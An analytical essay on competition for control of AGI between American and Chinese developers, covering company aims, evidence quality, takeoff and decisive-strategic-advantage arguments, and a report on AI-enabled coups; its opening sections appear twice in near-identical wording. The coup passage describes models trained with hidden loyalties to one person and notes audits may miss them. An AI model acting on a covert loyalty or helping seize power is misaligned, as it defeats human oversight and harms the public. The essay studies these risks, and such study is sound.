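# Power struggles on the road to AGI: competition for control among AI developers in the United States and China

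## What is claimed, by whom, and on what kind of evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it. Many of the people who run, study or regulate those companies expect a contest over who will control AGI, but they disagree about what the contest will do. Some think it will make development faster and less careful, while others think it will determine who holds power in the world afterwards. People often make both claims in the same speech, though the claims need very different evidence.

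There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, its partner and investor, chose to define it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. VietNamNet's *Mô hình siêu trí tuệ phải tạo ra ít nhất 100 tỷ* gives both definitions. It also reports that, under the companies' agreement as it stood in early 2025, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached the profit mark, so the definition determined, on paper, who could use the most capable models.

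*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The *frontier* is the most capable AI at a given time. A *developer* is a company that trains the most capable general models, and *compute* is the chips and computing time used to train and run these models. OpenAI alone had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure by October 2025, for roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

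A *lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. People disagree about how long the lead is and whether time is the right measure. Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would not match Fable, the top model of the American developer Anthropic, until the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* recounts the exchange. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has argued that the real gap is between originality and imitation rather than one of a year or two, according to *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋* (刘, 2026), a Chinese profile of four founders.

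*Control* is the power to decide how to build the most capable AI, who may use it and for what. A person, a company or a state can hold it, and arguments about control go wrong when they confuse one holder with another.

### The developers

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest American rival, in 2021. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies that make their money from other businesses. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which used its profits to buy more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American limits on exporting advanced chips took effect. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, came out of Tsinghua University, where Tang taught Yang Zhilin, now the head of Moonshot AI. The internet companies Alibaba and Tencent also train large models. Researchers from both spoke alongside Tang and Yang at a Beijing summit in January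 2026, and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated the discussion. The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them.

The aims of the heads of these companies range from pursuing a mission for humanity to building a bigger model, according to OpenAI itself, The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Inc. Russia, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* and CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*.

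| Company | Who runs it | Stated aim, or public position of its head | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | AGI that benefits all of humanity | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Capability gains slow enough for risk prevention to keep up | The Western Journal |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | A shared AI body like the physics laboratory CERN (an idea about ten years old) | Inc. Russia |
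| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No regulation that shields the present market leaders | Inc. Russia |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | Ever larger models, on a bet that scale still wins | Axios |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | To push the frontier forward, with China as a contributor and no longer a borrower | CNA |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, chief scientist | The next high ground in AGI within two years, ahead of income from apps | CNA |
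| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Models as the new gateway between people and the world | 刘 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | AI that ordinary people use and that improves through their use | 刘 |

### Inside companies, between companies, between states

Within a company, the dispute is over which person or body makes the final decisions. OpenAI's dispute has been public. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In an April 2026 statement, which TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* reproduces at length, Altman wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk "unilateral control" of the company. Such a dispute is unlikely at DeepSeek. Liang owns about 84 percent of the company and holds nearly all the votes, according to estimates in Herald Business' *China's AI 'big four'*. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark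 funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that when DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026, about $7.4 billion, Liang led the round himself, which secured his control.

Companies compete for customers, researchers and compute, and increasingly over rules. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI but have not agreed on its main points. Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, head of the chip-maker Nvidia, oppose such regulation. Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy part of its ability cheaply. Neither company has commented.

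Governments are concerned with whose companies reach the frontier and whether the other country may use what those companies build. In July 2026, Axios described very preliminary talks in Washington about restricting Chinese access to American models. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Hindustan Times reported that some Chinese officials likened Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software, to a nuclear weapon of the AI era.

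These levels overlap, as when a state overrules one of its own frontier developers. In June 2026, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic over security concerns, and the company closed access to its newest models for nearly three weeks.

### Three claims of rising strength

Discussions of the contest tend to run three claims together:

1. Rivalry changes the pace and safety of development.
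2. Fear of others' control motivates the people involved.
3. The struggle will decide who holds power afterwards.

An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022 is typical of the evidence for the first claim. He proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own machines. "We'd like to do it soon, before Stability or someone else does," he wrote, referring to the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The email came out in the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it in July 2026. Altman proposed this timetable because of a rival's likely next move, but the email proves less than it seems to because the hurry apparently came to little. In February 2025 he was still writing that OpenAI needed a different strategy on open models and that this was not its highest priority. The passage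 Willison quotes also doesn't mention safety.

Evidence for the second claim comes from a blog post that Altman wrote in April 2026, hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him blaming the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies on "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". The ring in the title is Tolkien's, which corrupts nearly everyone who touches it. The post is testimony about motive from someone who knows the people well but is also a party to their quarrels.

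Altman also made the third claim. In September 2026 he posted on X that "we could end up in a world with too much concentration of power", and added that the results could be extremely dystopian if one person or company used a very powerful AI to push its worldview on everyone else. The Western Journal reported the posts. In them, Altman warned of a possibility but didn't explain how it would come about or estimate how likely it was.

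Even if the 2022 plan had worked perfectly, with OpenAI publishing first and Stability unable to raise money, OpenAI would only have beaten a competitor in the market for small models. The third claim also requires evidence that a lead lasts long enough to matter, that it turns into a decisive strategic advantage (a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals), and that no government or group of rivals can take that advantage away. The email contains no evidence for any of these steps. Racing may even count against the third claim, because developers who all speed up in response to each other could reach AGI at about the same time, with nobody far enough ahead to dominate.

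Fear is not sufficient evidence either, because people can organise their careers around a danger that never arrives, even if their fear changes what they build and how fast. Conversely, one company might become dominant even if its founders cared only about revenue. The June restrictions on Anthropic are the right type of evidence for the third claim, since they concern who could overrule whom, and they suggest that a developer would not have control. But they are one case involving 2026 models, and I would not generalise from them to a company with superintelligence.

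## What is claimed, by whom, and on what kind of evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies in the United States and China say they are trying to build it. Many people who run, study or regulate those companies expect a contest over who will control AGI, but they disagree about the contest's effects. Some think it will make development faster and less careful, while others think it will determine who holds power in the world afterwards. Both claims often appear in the same speech, though they need very different evidence.

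There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, its partner and investor, defines it as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. VietNamNet's *Mô hình siêu trí tuệ phải tạo ra ít nhất 100 tỷ* gives both definitions and reports that, under the companies' agreement as it stood in early 2025, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI met the profit definition.

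*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The *frontier* is the most capable AI at a given time, and a *developer* is a company that trains the most capable general models. *Compute* means the chips and computing time used to train and run those models. By October 2025, OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure for roughly 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

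A *lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability. People disagree about how long the lead is and whether time is the right way to measure it. Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that China would not match Fable, the top model of the American developer Anthropic, until the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie, co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". Hindustan Times' *The Brains Who Powered China's Surprising AI Leap* recounts the exchange. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has argued that the real gap is between originality and imitation, rather than a year or two, according to a paraphrase in *中国最敢烧钱的4个男人，开始正面交锋* (刘, 2026), a profile of four Chinese founders.

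*Control* is the power to decide how to build the most capable AI, who may use it, and for what. A person, a company or a state can hold it, and an argument about control quickly goes wrong when the holder changes partway through.

### The developers

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, now OpenAI's closest American rival, in 2021. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division belong to companies that make their money from other businesses. In China, DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which used its profits to buy more than 10,000 Nvidia chips before American export controls on advanced chips took effect. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University, where Tang taught Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. The internet companies Alibaba and Tencent also train large models. Researchers from both spoke alongside Tang and Yang at a Beijing summit in January 2026,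 and ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated the discussion. The best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them.

The heads of these companies have goals ranging from a mission for humanity to building a bigger model, according to OpenAI itself, The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, Inc. Russia, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* and CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise*.

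| Company | Who runs it | Stated aim, or public position of its head | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | AGI that benefits all of humanity | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Capability gains slow enough for risk prevention to keep up | The Western Journal |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | A shared AI body like the physics laboratory CERN (an idea about ten years old) | Inc. Russia |
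| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Opposes regulation that, in his view, would shield the present market leaders | Inc. Russia |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Elon Musk | Ever larger models, on a bet that scale still wins | Axios |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | To push the frontier forward, with China as a contributor and no longer a borrower | CNA |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, chief scientist | The next high ground in AGI within two years, ahead of income from apps | CNA |
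| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin | Models as the new gateway between people and the world | 刘 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie | AI that ordinary people use and that improves through their use | 刘 |

### Inside companies, between companies, between states

Inside a company, the dispute is over which person or body makes the final decisions. At OpenAI this dispute has been public. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length an April 2026 statement in which Altman wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk "unilateral control" of the company. There is little room for such a dispute at DeepSeek, because Liang owns about 84 percent of the company and holds nearly all the votes, according to estimates in Herald Business' *China's AI 'big four'*. Jiang (2026) reported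 in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that when DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026, about $7.4 billion, Liang kept control by leading the round himself.

Companies compete for customers, researchers and compute, and increasingly over rules. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI but have not agreed on its main points. Anthropic has accused Zhipu and Moonshot of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to copy part of its ability cheaply. Neither company has commented.

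Governments are concerned with whose companies reach the frontier and whether the other side is allowed to use what those companies build. In July 2026, Axios described very preliminary talks in Washington about restricting Chinese access to American models. Reuters had reported the same week that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to Chinese models. Hindustan Times reported that some Chinese officials likened Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software, to a nuclear weapon of the AI era.

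These levels overlap. In June 2026 the American government imposed export controls over security concerns on Anthropic, an American company then at the frontier of AI development. The company's newest models stayed restricted for nearly three weeks.

### Three claims of rising strength

Discussions of the contest tend to run three claims together:

1. Rivalry changes the pace and safety of development.
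2. Fear of others' control motivates the people involved.
3. The struggle will decide who holds power afterwards.

An email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022 is typical of the evidence on pace. He proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own machines. "We'd like to do it soon, before Stability or someone else does," he wrote, referring to the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted it in July 2026. It shows Altman basing a proposed timetable on what a rival was likely to do, but the urgency apparently had little effect. In February 2025 he was still writing that OpenAI needed a different strategy on open models and that this was not its highest priority. The passage that Willison quotes also doesn't mention safety.

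Altman wrote about motive in a blog post in April 2026, hours after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him blaming the drama between AI companies on "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'". The ring is Tolkien's, which corrupts most of those who touch it. The post is testimony from someone who knows the people well but is also a party to the quarrels he describes.

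Altman also made the claim about power, posting on X in September 2026 that "we could end up in a world with too much concentration of power". He added that the results could be extremely dystopian if one person or company used a very powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else. The Western Journal carried the posts. In the quoted lines, he warns of a possibility but doesn't explain how it would come about or estimate how likely it is.

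If the 2022 plan had worked perfectly, with OpenAI publishing first and Stability unable to raise money, OpenAI would have beaten a rival in the market for small models. To show that such a win could lead to lasting power over everyone else, someone would also need evidence that a lead lasts long enough to matter, that it turns into a *decisive strategic advantage* (a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals), and that no government or group of rivals can take that advantage away. The email provides no evidence for any of these. Racing may even make dominance less likely, because developers who all speed up in response to each other could reach AGI at about the same time.

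People's fear of a danger doesn't show that it will arrive either, even if they organise their careers around it and it changes what they build and how fast. Conversely, one company might end up dominant even if its founders cared only about revenue. The June restrictions on Anthropic are at least the right type of evidence, because they concern who could overrule whom, and they are evidence against control by developers. But they are a single case involving 2026 models, and it is unclear how far they apply to a company with superintelligence.

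### What each kind of source can show

A chief executive's public essay is better evidence of what he wants readers to believe than of why he acts. Altman published the ring post days after a critical profile in *The New Yorker* and before a trial in which Musk was seeking his removal. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reports Altman's remedy, "for no one to have the ring", and notes that he has raised billions largely on the strength of his rhetoric. Amodei's essay of September 2026 argued for *pacing*, or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. About six weeks later, as Parekh (2026) observed in *AI*, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in the same week that Altman's case against a single superintelligence appeared on a podcast. A speaker's interest in an argument doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to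 check whether he said the same thing in private.

Court documents sometimes make it possible to compare public reasons with private ones. In a letter to staff in May 2025, which Živě.cz's *Elon Musk se může radovat. OpenAI zůstane neziskovou organizací* prints in translation, Altman presented open models as part of putting AI in everyone's hands, while also arguing for a corporate structure that could raise far more money. The 2022 email gave the board another reason for releasing a model openly, which was that it would discourage others from releasing similar ones and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Both reasons may have been sincere, and the two texts are more than two years apart, but the public letter gives no hint of the private reason. Court documents are also an incomplete record, because lawyers pick the exhibits that help their side and some records no longer exist.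 According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, Ilya Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, gathered seventy pages of Slack messages against Altman in 2023 and sent them as disappearing messages.

Leaked remarks are even less certain. In July 2026, a transcript of a nearly four-hour meeting that Liang held with potential investors in May spread across Chinese social media. Feng notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026) that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. One part has some support, because Jiang had already reported in June that Liang kept telling investors he was committed to AGI. But Liang was speaking to investors, and a grand aim helps to raise money. Fundraising also affects how much weight to give Tang's internal letter, which declares that Zhipu will have failed if it does not "reach the summit". Zhipu had sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares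 two days before, and 字母榜 interprets the letter in *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走"三座大山* (2026) as an account of where that money will go.

Secondhand reports add errors of their own. In autumn 2026 Altman described to staff three ways the contest might end, including one in which a single firm shuts out all others. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the remarks. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* says he favours international oversight, but Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's position is still unclear and that some employees took one of the remarks as a dig at Anthropic.

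Formal models rest on assumptions rather than testimony. In a typical model, several imaginary teams race to build AI. Each chooses how much speed to give up for safety, the fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how cautious the winner was. The modeller then calculates what a self-interested team would choose, and how that choice changes when another team joins or the gap between teams narrows. This can show that a conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that real developers face the same trade-off. The modeller chooses the assumptions, and may have a policy in mind when doing so.

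Written scenarios describe the future as a story with dates, so an author has to say what happens next and spell out steps that are easy to skip in a general argument. They persuade more than they should, even though a story of five steps, each 80 percent likely given the ones before, comes true only about a third of the time. An author who wants a policy adopted also has a reason to choose a vivid path over a likely one.

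A lobbying paper is the best evidence of what a company wants from a government, but it is poor evidence for its factual claims, such as how close China is to the United States in AI. The same caution applies to spoken lobbying, such as the argument by Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, that frontier regulation would mainly protect the incumbents. They may be right, but Zuckerberg's company is trying to catch up with those incumbents, and Huang's sells chips to the competing developers.

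Capability measurements are the closest to neutral evidence, provided someone other than the developer makes them. Zhipu's claim that its GLM-5.3 model matches Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cybersecurity is a self-assessment. A score also measures only ability on certain tasks on a certain date. Moonshot's Kimi K3 passed Fable 5 on leaderboards in July 2026, according to 刘, but within two days Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the chips to serve them.

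### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **What drove the founders?** Altman's ring post puts the wish to control AGI at the centre. Money, scientific ambition and personal dislike would explain many of the same events.
2. **How long do leads last?** If rivals catch up within months, being first may be worth little. A lead could grow if AI systems begin to improve AI systems, each gain speeding up the next, which is what *recursive self-improvement* means.
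3. **What does China want?** Tang and Liang both speak of AGI, but founders do not speak for Beijing, and a government can want strong AI for its factories and armed forces without racing for superintelligence.
4. **What does rivalry do to safety?** It might lead developers to skip tests. It might also punish a company whose model causes a scandal.
5. **Who can overrule a developer?** The candidates are its board, its investors, its suppliers of chips and its government, and any of them might lose that power as the models grow stronger.

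## Will one developer take control, or will rivals check one another?

In mid-October 2026 Sam Altman described to OpenAI's staff three ways the contest over superintelligence might end. Governments could set up an international inspectorate, the leading developers could merge, or one company could become strong enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run large models. The Information reported the briefing on 19 October, according to Correio do Estado's *Sam Altman alerta para um possível final "terrível"*, and the other accounts rely on The Information's unnamed sources.

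The inspectorate would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, auditing the strongest systems and tracking how much computing power and electricity developers use. It would need the cooperation of the countries that build frontier models, including China, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI had publicly proposed such a body in May 2023. Altman named the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis's old idea of a CERN for AI. The developers would combine, or work under one organisation that supplies models to member countries. The reasoning, according to the Argentine news site Infobae, is that labs that no longer compete have no incentive to release ever stronger systems without enough safety checks.

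Altman called the single-winner ending the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has warned since the early 2000s that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on the history of these ideas, credits Yudkowsky with the term "pivotal act", which means using a safe AI to halt every competing and possibly unsafe project without asking anyone. His usual example is melting all GPUs. But Yudkowsky had in mind an emergency measure against extinction. Altman described a company that first gets rich as its AI improves itself and its economic advantage grows, until it can cut its rivals off from chips without having to melt any GPUs.

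Altman told the staff, "Obviously I think that one's terrible," and said he had included it only for completeness. He also told them that OpenAI could not afford to lose ground to competitors, The News International reported. If every developer that fears a single winner also refuses to fall behind, that fear won't slow any of them down. Altman seems to have seen this problem, since he complained that there were few proposals for a "speed limit" on AI and almost no workable ones. A month earlier, he had told staff that OpenAI could pace its development, perhaps together with other labs, though some might refuse (Ghaffary and Metz, *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, 2026). He and his chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, have also publicly called for an international body that could slow frontier development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely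 automating everything is not the future we want"*.

The merger would also leave one organisation in charge of the frontier. It differs from the ending Altman called terrible in who runs that organisation and whether outsiders can overrule it, so dividing the possibilities into "one or many" is slightly misleading. But nobody has agreed to a merger or an inspectorate. Without either, the outcome depends on whether one company could get far ahead of the others and whether they could stop it.

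### The argument for a single winner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument most of its vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for complete world domination. A project that used such an advantage to become the only decision-maker at the top would form what he calls a "singleton". In his account, much depends on how long the takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) lasts compared with the first project's lead over the second. If takeoff lasts days and the runner-up is months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up begins. If it lasts decades, many projects go through it at the same time. If it lasts several months, either outcome is possible.

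Bostrom expected automated research to produce a quick takeoff. He treats the speed of improvement as the effort and skill going into the system divided by the difficulty of improving it further. People supply the effort at first, but after a point he calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on his book, summarises his conclusion that a fast or medium takeoff looks likely, though he could not exclude a slow one. The summariser called this one of the book's most controversial arguments and did not think it held. Katja Grace (2014) raised a related difficulty in *Superintelligence 7*, the group's discussion of decisive strategic advantage. Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving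 about as fast.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a single winner could emerge even without a sudden takeoff. Many people who reject a sudden takeoff conclude otherwise. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he put the chance at 30 percent or more that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chose to.

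Kokotajlo draws his evidence from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. In a dogfight, newer planes would lose to aircraft built 30 years earlier only if they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, so several great powers kept each other in check. But if technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of progress would take between three years and about four months.

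In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use everything that others publish, plus whatever it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secret discoveries is therefore ahead of every other project, even if it produces a small share of the world's discoveries. If the world publishes 100 discoveries a month, and the leader keeps 12 more secret while the runner-up keeps 10, then after ten months the leader has 1,120 to work with and the runner-up has 1,100, a gap of less than 2 percent. Secrecy alone gives only a slight advantage in this example, so Kokotajlo also needs to assume that projects with more discoveries make new ones faster.

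His argument also depends on the hoard staying secret. He argued that technology would advance 10 to 100 times faster but that leaks and successful spying would not, because people and institutions would still be much the same. He cited the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. In his scenario, a leader starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which implies that progress has sped up beyond his starting range of 10 to 100 times. Within that range, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and reaching the 30-year mark takes a speed-up of at least 60 times.

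Another of his assumptions has held up poorly. In 2019 Kokotajlo thought a leading project could "go quiet" for about five years on investors' money, and he pointed to DeepMind, which had never made a profit. Developers now sell access to their strong models to help pay for compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed confidentially to go public. Every query gives an outsider some of the model's output, which can be used for distillation. A developer can keep its best model in-house and sell the second-best one. It would then have to justify to shareholders a very expensive model that brings in no revenue, although a model that speeds up research might be worth the loss.

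### How the speed of growth changes a lead

A simple equation shows what must be true for a leader to pull away. Let A be a developer's capability, and suppose it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kA^φ

where k sets the basic speed and φ (the Greek letter phi) describes how much existing capability helps to produce more. When φ is 1, a developer that is twice as capable progresses twice as fast. Below 1 the benefit is weaker than that, perhaps because the easy discoveries have gone. Above 1 it is stronger, which is the case that people have in mind when they talk about recursive self-improvement running away.

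Suppose a leader with capability L and a follower with capability F both obey the equation with the same k. The ratio L/F then grows at the proportional rate k(L^(φ−1) − F^(φ−1)). Since L is larger than F, the ratio shrinks when φ is below 1, stays constant when φ equals 1, and grows when φ is above 1.

In this example, k is 0.1 a month, the leader starts at 2 and the follower starts at 1. When φ = 1, growth is exponential and A = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. For other values of φ, A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)kt.

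| φ | Leader after ten months | Follower after ten months | Ratio | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | about 1.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 23.3 | 4.0 | about 5.8 | 5.9 |

The last column gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and in each row this time is the same at the start and at the end. The follower passes through the same levels as the leader, but later, so the delay never grows. However, the gap in level that each month of delay represents changes. Being six months behind another country could therefore be a mild disadvantage or a hopeless one, depending on φ.

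This is an illustration, not a forecast. With φ at 1.5, the leader's capability becomes infinite after about 14 months, so the equation must stop holding before then. It also leaves out at least three factors that could reverse the result.

Copying can help a follower keep up with the leader. Suppose the follower also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by distillation, spying or reading published research. With φ at 1.5, closing about 4 percent a month is enough at first to stop the ratio between them from widening. By the time the two developers have reached 8 and 4, the follower needs to close about 8 percent a month to keep the ratio at 2. A leader on this path therefore pulls further ahead if the rate of copying stays fixed, but not if copying speeds up along with everything else.

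Chip supply also matters. Both developers have the same k in the table, but a developer with more compute can run more experiments and would presumably have a higher k. If the follower's k were 0.16 instead of 0.1, it would catch up with the leader in ten months even with φ at 1.5. Runaway growth amplifies any advantage, which may be a larger supply of chips rather than an earlier start. A shortage of chips or electricity could also lower φ for every developer, because better software cannot immediately increase the supply of either.

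Third, the model leaves out the state. A government can seize the leader's data centres, fund its rival or forbid exports, and changing the value of φ cannot represent any of these actions.

Models already do part of their developers' research, so some feedback exists, but this does not show that φ is above 1. OpenAI has backed away from its goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and Altman and Pachocki now write of a "tandem" of people and machines.

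### From a lead to wealth, and from wealth to power

The usual next step in the argument is that a lead in AI capability brings wealth, which can then bring power. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, applied the same reasoning to national economies. Countries that all grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But if AGI brings a period in which growth itself keeps accelerating, the largest economy pulls further ahead, and if that period lasts long enough, that economy ends up producing more than 99 percent of the world's output. This route interested Davidson because the leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

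He thought the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to, and he set aside the question of whether other countries would intervene militarily. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay made a stronger claim. Once AI does the research, the commenter argued, no human employee will know the secrets and no human spy can join the staff, so most of the leaks that help followers today will stop. The commenter concluded that even a small nation with a head start of years, or possibly months, could outgrow everyone else unless the rest of the world attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

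Davidson's essay is about countries, and a company would start with far fewer resources. One estimate in Grace's 2014 discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output, and that after a thousandfold gain it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Budgets have since grown, and a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the total that Christiano called modest. Another participant thought this standard was too high, because a project that controlled the armies of the northern hemisphere would not need to own half the economy.

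Davidson made that shortcut his subject in a report with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), which he discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Their starting point is that anyone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the ministries running, and workers have to turn up, so a sufficiently unpopular coup can fail because people refuse. If AI systems can do the work of the army and much of the economy, a small group could go ahead without those people. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, another podcast interview, sets out three routes:

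1. In a military coup, the group subverts armed forces that already exist and have come to depend on AI.
2. With self-built hard power, a private group creates AI-controlled forces of its own.
3. In autocratisation, leaders who won an election use AI to dismantle the checks and balances on their office.

A secret loyalty could help with any of these. Someone inside a developer could train a model to behave normally while covertly serving one person. If that model later spread through an army or a civil service, the loyalty would spread with it. Openly loyal AI is also a danger, such as when a head of state fills posts with systems that obey him instead of the law. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about exclusive access, where a few people inside a company or government can use capabilities that nobody else has or even knows about.

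The safeguards they propose follow from these dangers. Developers would forbid their models to help with a coup, even if the head of the company asks. They would audit models for hidden loyalties, tighten security so that an insider cannot secretly alter a model, and disclose what their systems can do and how they are using their compute. They would also share the most powerful capabilities with several institutions, so that no single office controls them. Governments would require military AI to follow the law, and would avoid depending on one supplier for it. The audits are probably the weakest of these measures, because the person with the best opportunity to insert a loyalty may also decide what the auditors see.

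In the report's version of the argument for a single winner, the winner needs a smaller lead because it takes over one state rather than the world. Dominating the world would mean beating every rival, including foreign governments with advanced AI. To take over one state, a group needs better AI than the people there who would resist, and only for as long as the takeover lasts. A lead of a few months might be enough, and how far behind a foreign rival is hardly matters if it cannot intervene. The people who seize power could also come from the government, with the developer supplying the tools willingly or under orders, in which case the developer would not be the one taking control.

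### The argument for several rivals

Altman argued publicly for competition in November 2026 on *Figuring Out*, the Indian podcaster Raj Shamani's show. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Shamani asked him why starting his own laboratory would reduce the danger from a super-powerful AI. Altman replied that he believed in pluralism and saw two "cartoonish" ways for AI to go really wrong. People could lose control to systems far more capable than they are, or one person, company or country could become far too powerful relative to everyone else. NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"* quotes him calling such concentration "very unstable" and adding, "I don't think only us having it is good either." TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* reports that he thought it "much better for the world" to have several competing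 AI efforts with slightly different approaches.

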